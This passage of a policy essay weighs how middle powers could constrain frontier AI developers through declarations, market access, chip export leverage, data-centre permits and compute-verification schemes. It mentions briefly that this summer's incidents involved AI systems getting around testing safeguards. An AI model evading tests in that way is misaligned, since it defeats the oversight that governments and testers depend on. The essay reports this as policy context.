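| Test results | Not covered | Signatories publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository |
| Whistleblowers | Not covered | Governments commit to confidential channels |
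| Deadlines | None | None |

The Paris Call is broader, but its commitment on testing is weaker. Developers need only support evaluation "where appropriate" and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now gives testers three days with a model before release could keep doing so.

The commitment to shutdown mechanisms is firmer. It covers models that a company uses internally, which matters because the summer's incidents happened during tests. But companies don't have to show an outsider that the mechanism works. Signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The effect of that promise depends on how demanding a country's standards are, and it could be very small in Canada, which had no general AI law when Prime Minister Mark Carney signed.

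Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on both lists. Fifteen September signatories, including Germany and Australia, were not on the Paris list as of 10 November. Some may have signed since, or may not have been asked in time. Still, governments were more willing to demand mandatory testing when the companies weren't signing the same document.

### No teeth, or a first step

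In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a research and advocacy group, complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth. Stanciuc also notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. In Canada, a critic quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggested that anyone wondering how well the industry's voluntary standards work should "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge", the town where a banned ChatGPT user killed eight people.

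The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, wants governments to act through national law. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written after the September meetings, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls but asked every country to license AI systems before companies develop and release them. He also wants countries to hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

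Barrot answers that regulation takes time, and he describes the Security Council meeting as the first stage of a slow but "irréversible" international effort. Macron said the Paris meeting had won commitments on independent evaluation, incident alerts and companies' responsibility. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, made the more modest claim that his country was "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*).

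The defence has some merit, because companies that have publicly promised shutdown mechanisms will find it more awkward to oppose a law requiring them, and officials can reuse the wording. "Irreversible" is harder to accept, because this kind of diplomacy has gone backwards before. Governments discussed the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in 2023, but Transformer's *Leaked* reports that the draft statement for the Paris summit of February 2025 barely mentioned risks and didn't follow up on earlier commitments. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* makes a similar criticism of the 2026 summit in New Delhi. More than 80 countries sent delegations, but in CeSIA's view the final declaration, which had seven "chakras", contained no constraints.

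Incidents seem to have restored governments' interest in safety. The September signatories mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards, and Barrot gives the same reason for the Security Council meeting. If incidents are driving this interest, governments may lose it again after a year without any.

### A report that more than 30 countries asked for

The International AI Safety Report is meant to establish what researchers know, not to secure commitments. Governments launched it at the Bletchley summit, and more than 30 countries, including China and the United States, gave it their mandate. Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026. Britain's science and technology ministry provides operational support, so a middle power bears at least a good part of the cost.

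The writers review published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong, and how well the known safeguards work. Where experts disagree, they try to describe the disagreement. This is useful to a government with three officials working on AI, because they could never read the literature themselves, and a summary from OpenAI or Google would come from an interested party.

There is little evidence that governments use the report. The first edition came out less than two weeks before the 2025 Paris summit, too late to have much effect on a statement that diplomats had already drafted. Still, the draft says little about risks, so it shows little sign of the report's influence. Neither of the 2026 declarations cites the report. The Paris Call mentions five earlier processes and meetings, from the G7's Hiroshima process to the September call, but not the report. The Paris signatories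 single out cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which the report also covers, but they could have taken that list from the companies' safety policies.

Officials may rely on the report in unpublished briefings. A researcher could get a better idea of its use by searching laws, impact assessments and parliamentary papers in the 30-odd countries for citations, and checking whether any of them support a decision. There is now also a separate UN-backed scientific panel. According to Aguirre, it warned in September, on the day Finland and Norway published their call, that current safeguards were "unravelling".

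### Build together or shut companies out

The main proposal for a coalition to develop AI comes from Bengio and colleagues at universities and policy groups in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Their paper, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, calls for countries to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025). The forum supports the idea, arguing that AI capabilities are so concentrated that cooperation is essential to other states' sovereignty, competitiveness and security.

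A shared developer would solve the access problem for at least one set of models, because the member governments would own them. Government testers could see the training data, stop a run and publish what they found. But they would learn little about the newest American systems unless the shared models were close to the frontier, and getting there would take a great deal of money. The project would also add another competitor to a race that many of the project's supporters consider dangerous. Whether it would make the world safer depends on whether the members would hold a model back when a rival was about to release something similar, which nobody can know in advance.

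Aguirre's plan is cheaper because it relies on laws instead of laboratories. He addresses each country separately, but exclusion from a market would have far more effect if countries imposed it together. The international institution proposed by the September signatories would require the least from governments, at least until it had to enforce something.

All of these depend on having something that the leading developers or their governments need.

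### What a market is worth

The 20 countries behind the September call produced roughly 15% of the world's economic output in 2024. The share rises to about a quarter if the whole European Union is counted, since the Commission signed. If a developer with US$60 billion in annual revenue sold its products in proportion to output, it would lose US$9 billion a year if excluded from the 20 countries and about US$15 billion if excluded from the larger group. The real share of revenue could be higher or lower, because rich countries probably buy more AI than their output suggests, but so do American companies.

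But a developer would lose less by selling the coalition a restricted version of its models, or releasing them there later, than by leaving. Meta did something like this in 2024, when it withheld its multimodal Llama models from the European Union over regulatory uncertainty while Americans went on using them. A developer can easily follow rules about how a chatbot behaves in one market without changing the chatbot elsewhere.

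Rules about training are different because a company normally trains a frontier model once for the whole world. If the coalition required outside inspection of every training run, a company couldn't comply for its German users alone. Making market access depend on such rules could therefore change the company's behaviour everywhere, but the company or its government is also most likely to fight this kind of demand.

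The European Union already has some of the necessary powers. Under its AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that expected to gain more than 3% of its annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth, by releasing a model early might pay the fine, so the power to order a model's withdrawal matters more.

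The bigger obstacle is political will. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* criticises the Commission for loosening its AI rules in the name of simplification and letting providers exempt some of their own systems. The United States can also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Such tariffs could hit industries unrelated to AI, such as German carmaking.

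### Forty-four machines

In theory, the chip supply chain gives a few middle powers an unusually strong position. Manufacturers print the finest patterns on advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The German company Zeiss supplies the mirrors, so a Dutch–German coalition controls the entire supply of new EUV machines, which no AI developer could replace within several years. Both countries signed the September call.

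Suppose the two governments refused export licences for a year, to force the leading developers to accept outside inspection. ASML's sales give an idea of what would happen:

- ASML sold about 220 EUV machines from 2017 to 2023, and nearly all of them should still be usable
- it sold 44 more in 2024, which enlarged the world's stock by 44 ÷ 220, or 20%, so an embargo that year would have held the stock at about 220 machines instead of 264
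- those machines brought in about €8.3 billion, or 29% of the company's revenue of €28.3 billion

So complete control of the supply would give the coalition only a delayed slowdown, because the 220 existing machines would continue to print chips and a new machine takes months to install and bring into full production. Manufacturers would presumably prioritize AI chips, which are among the most profitable, and let chips for phones and laptops run short. Refusing to service existing machines would work faster, because they need regular maintenance and parts, but it would do even more damage to other industries.

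The Netherlands would bear most of the cost. If the 20 September signatories compensated ASML in equal shares, each would owe about €415 million, which Iceland and Moldova could hardly pay.

The embargo would also hurt the wrong companies first, because ASML sells mostly to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, while OpenAI and Anthropic are several steps further down the supply chain. South Korea would be a valuable coalition member because two of its companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, but it joined neither declaration. Japan, which supplies most of the light-sensitive chemicals for EUV printing, joined only the Paris Call.

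ASML also depends on the United States. It makes the light source for its machines in San Diego, and American export law reaches many foreign products that contain American technology. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines from China since 2019, under American pressure. That shows an embargo on these machines can work when the United States wants it, but using one against American companies would be different.

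### Electricity, people and meeting rooms

Norway, Iceland and Canada have plentiful hydroelectric power, and the United Arab Emirates has energy and capital. Since AI companies need both, a host country could attach conditions to a data centre's permit, such as requiring the operator to keep records of large training runs, allow inspections and report serious incidents. This would work best for a centre that already exists, because its owner can't move the building. Before construction, the company can take its plans to a country with fewer requirements, and most large AI data centres are in the United States. In November, the Canadian government proposed to back 500 megawatts of capacity, which is less than a single large American campus can use.

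Joint conditions would prevent a bidding war between host countries, but each host would be tempted to offer an exception. For example, a minister who has promised jobs to a town won't want to lose the project over inspection rights.

Research talent is hard to use as leverage because a government can't withhold people. It can instead pay them to work on a shared project, as Canada and Germany have agreed to do through LawZero. This is small compared with what the Blueprint proposes, but it is an example of two middle powers pooling money and researchers. Higher American salaries could draw those researchers away.

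Countries that don't own the leading developers can also bring rivals together, and they have achieved more this way. France got Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to answer to the Security Council. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, though his government didn't sign. Finland and Norway gathered signatures from Africa, Asia and the Gulf as well as Europe.

Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency. The declarations set no deadline, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has now asked states to create a global safety framework within a year (Euronews' *Guterres presse les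 États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026)).

A host can't make a great power agree, though. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the same week as the September call. Hosts also tend to add participants and topics until a meeting has little clear purpose. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* contrasts the first two summits, which had few participants and a tight focus on safety, with the larger 2025 summit in Paris.

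### Checking without trusting

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit dangerous training, each would want proof that the other was complying. Middle powers could develop the tools before anyone asks for them. One approach that researchers have suggested would go roughly like this:

1. A country declares its large data centres and the number of advanced chips in each.
2. The chips or the network equipment record how much computing each job uses, in a form that the owner can't secretly alter.
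3. The developer keeps encrypted snapshots of a model as it trains.
4. Inspectors pick a few short stretches of training at random and rerun them, to see whether the results match the snapshots.

The inspectors would not need to publish the model to check that the declared training took place. Anyone cheating would have to falsify the records consistently or train in a secret data centre.

Many middle powers have the necessary skills in cryptography, chip security and machine learning. Both sides might also accept a Norwegian or Singaporean inspector when they wouldn't both accept an American or Chinese one. But companies elsewhere design most of the chips, and would have to build in the recording features or let someone add them. Data centres could also be hidden, though large ones use so much power that they would be hard to conceal completely. The scheme also assumes that limiting computing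 will remain a good way to limit danger. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a hundredth of the computing, there would be far more sites to inspect.

Verification could remove one excuse for refusing an agreement, though it gives middle powers no way to force one. It also doesn't require anyone to start a trade war. That makes it one of the more sensible things for a country with good universities and little market power to work on now.

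### Why a coalition might not hold

The sceptics' best evidence is how much middle powers depend on American technology. When the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June, other countries could do little except wait. Their hospitals, banks and ministries also run on American cloud services. The Nordic and Baltic digital ministers adopted a joint statement in November about relying too heavily on a few providers. A coalition that threatened to exclude OpenAI would risk Washington cutting off something its members needed much more.

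Dependence on American services is also a reason for countries to cooperate, because a country alone has even less protection. But members are better off preparing first, because a coalition can't credibly threaten to give up those services if it has no substitute for them.

The members are less competitive than their separate initiatives might suggest. France and Finland led separate declarations within seven weeks, and Burnham wants his own agreement, but Finland signed the French declaration, which cites the Finnish one. Conflicting interests are probably a more serious problem than competition for credit. Germany exports cars to the United States, the Emirates buy American chips for their data centres, and Norway can withstand a trade dispute better than Kenya can. Each member would drop out on different terms, and Washington can negotiate with them one at a time.

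National champions may do the most damage. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the makers of foundation models, the large models that other products are built on. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha stood to benefit. According to the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, Macron presented a "third way" in AI at the 2025 Paris summit and raised a lot of investment. France now asks for independent evaluation of the most advanced models.

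These positions are compatible as long as the "most advanced" models are American or Chinese, but would conflict if Mistral or Cohere caught up. The companies' signatures on the Paris Call offer limited reassurance, since they agreed to the same "where appropriate" qualifier as everyone else. A coalition could test its sincerity by applying its strictest rules to its members' companies first, even though their models are less dangerous. That would be unpopular at home, but it would make the demand on American developers much harder to dismiss as protectionism.

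### What national institutes can contribute

Mila, the Vector Institute and the Alan Turing Institute can't close a market or block the export of a machine. Parliaments, trade ministries and energy regulators hold those powers, and a minister could use them even if the country had no AI institute. More research funding would barely increase that kind of leverage.

Governments need researchers to say what the rules should require. The Paris signatories promised common technical standards, comparable test results and a public repository, and named the international network of safety institutes as a body that could help. In its founding mission statement (ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*), the network had already planned to share research and the results of domestic tests "as appropriate", a qualification the Paris Call repeats. A country with no specialists of its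 own will have to accept someone else's decision about which results are comparable.

Most of that work falls to the safety institutes, but they are small and draw on the same universities as the national institutes. A Canada CIFAR AI Chair, for example, could work on tamper-proof records of training for five years without needing access to a frontier model until near the end. Few companies would pay for this research, because few want inspectors, so public money would probably fund work that wouldn't otherwise be done. None of the Canadian safety grants awarded by March 2026 appears to be mainly about verifying an international agreement.

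The institutes also supply people whom several governments trust. Bengio chaired the safety report, co-wrote the Blueprint and signed the Paris Call on behalf of LawZero, after decades of research in Montreal unrelated to diplomacy. Mila is the only national AI institute among the seven organisations behind the Blueprint. Most of this influence comes from one unusually famous scientist, and governments can't plan on producing another. But they can make it easier for less famous researchers to spend a year at a safety institute or on a negotiating team, by counting that time in their favour when their chairs come up for renewal.
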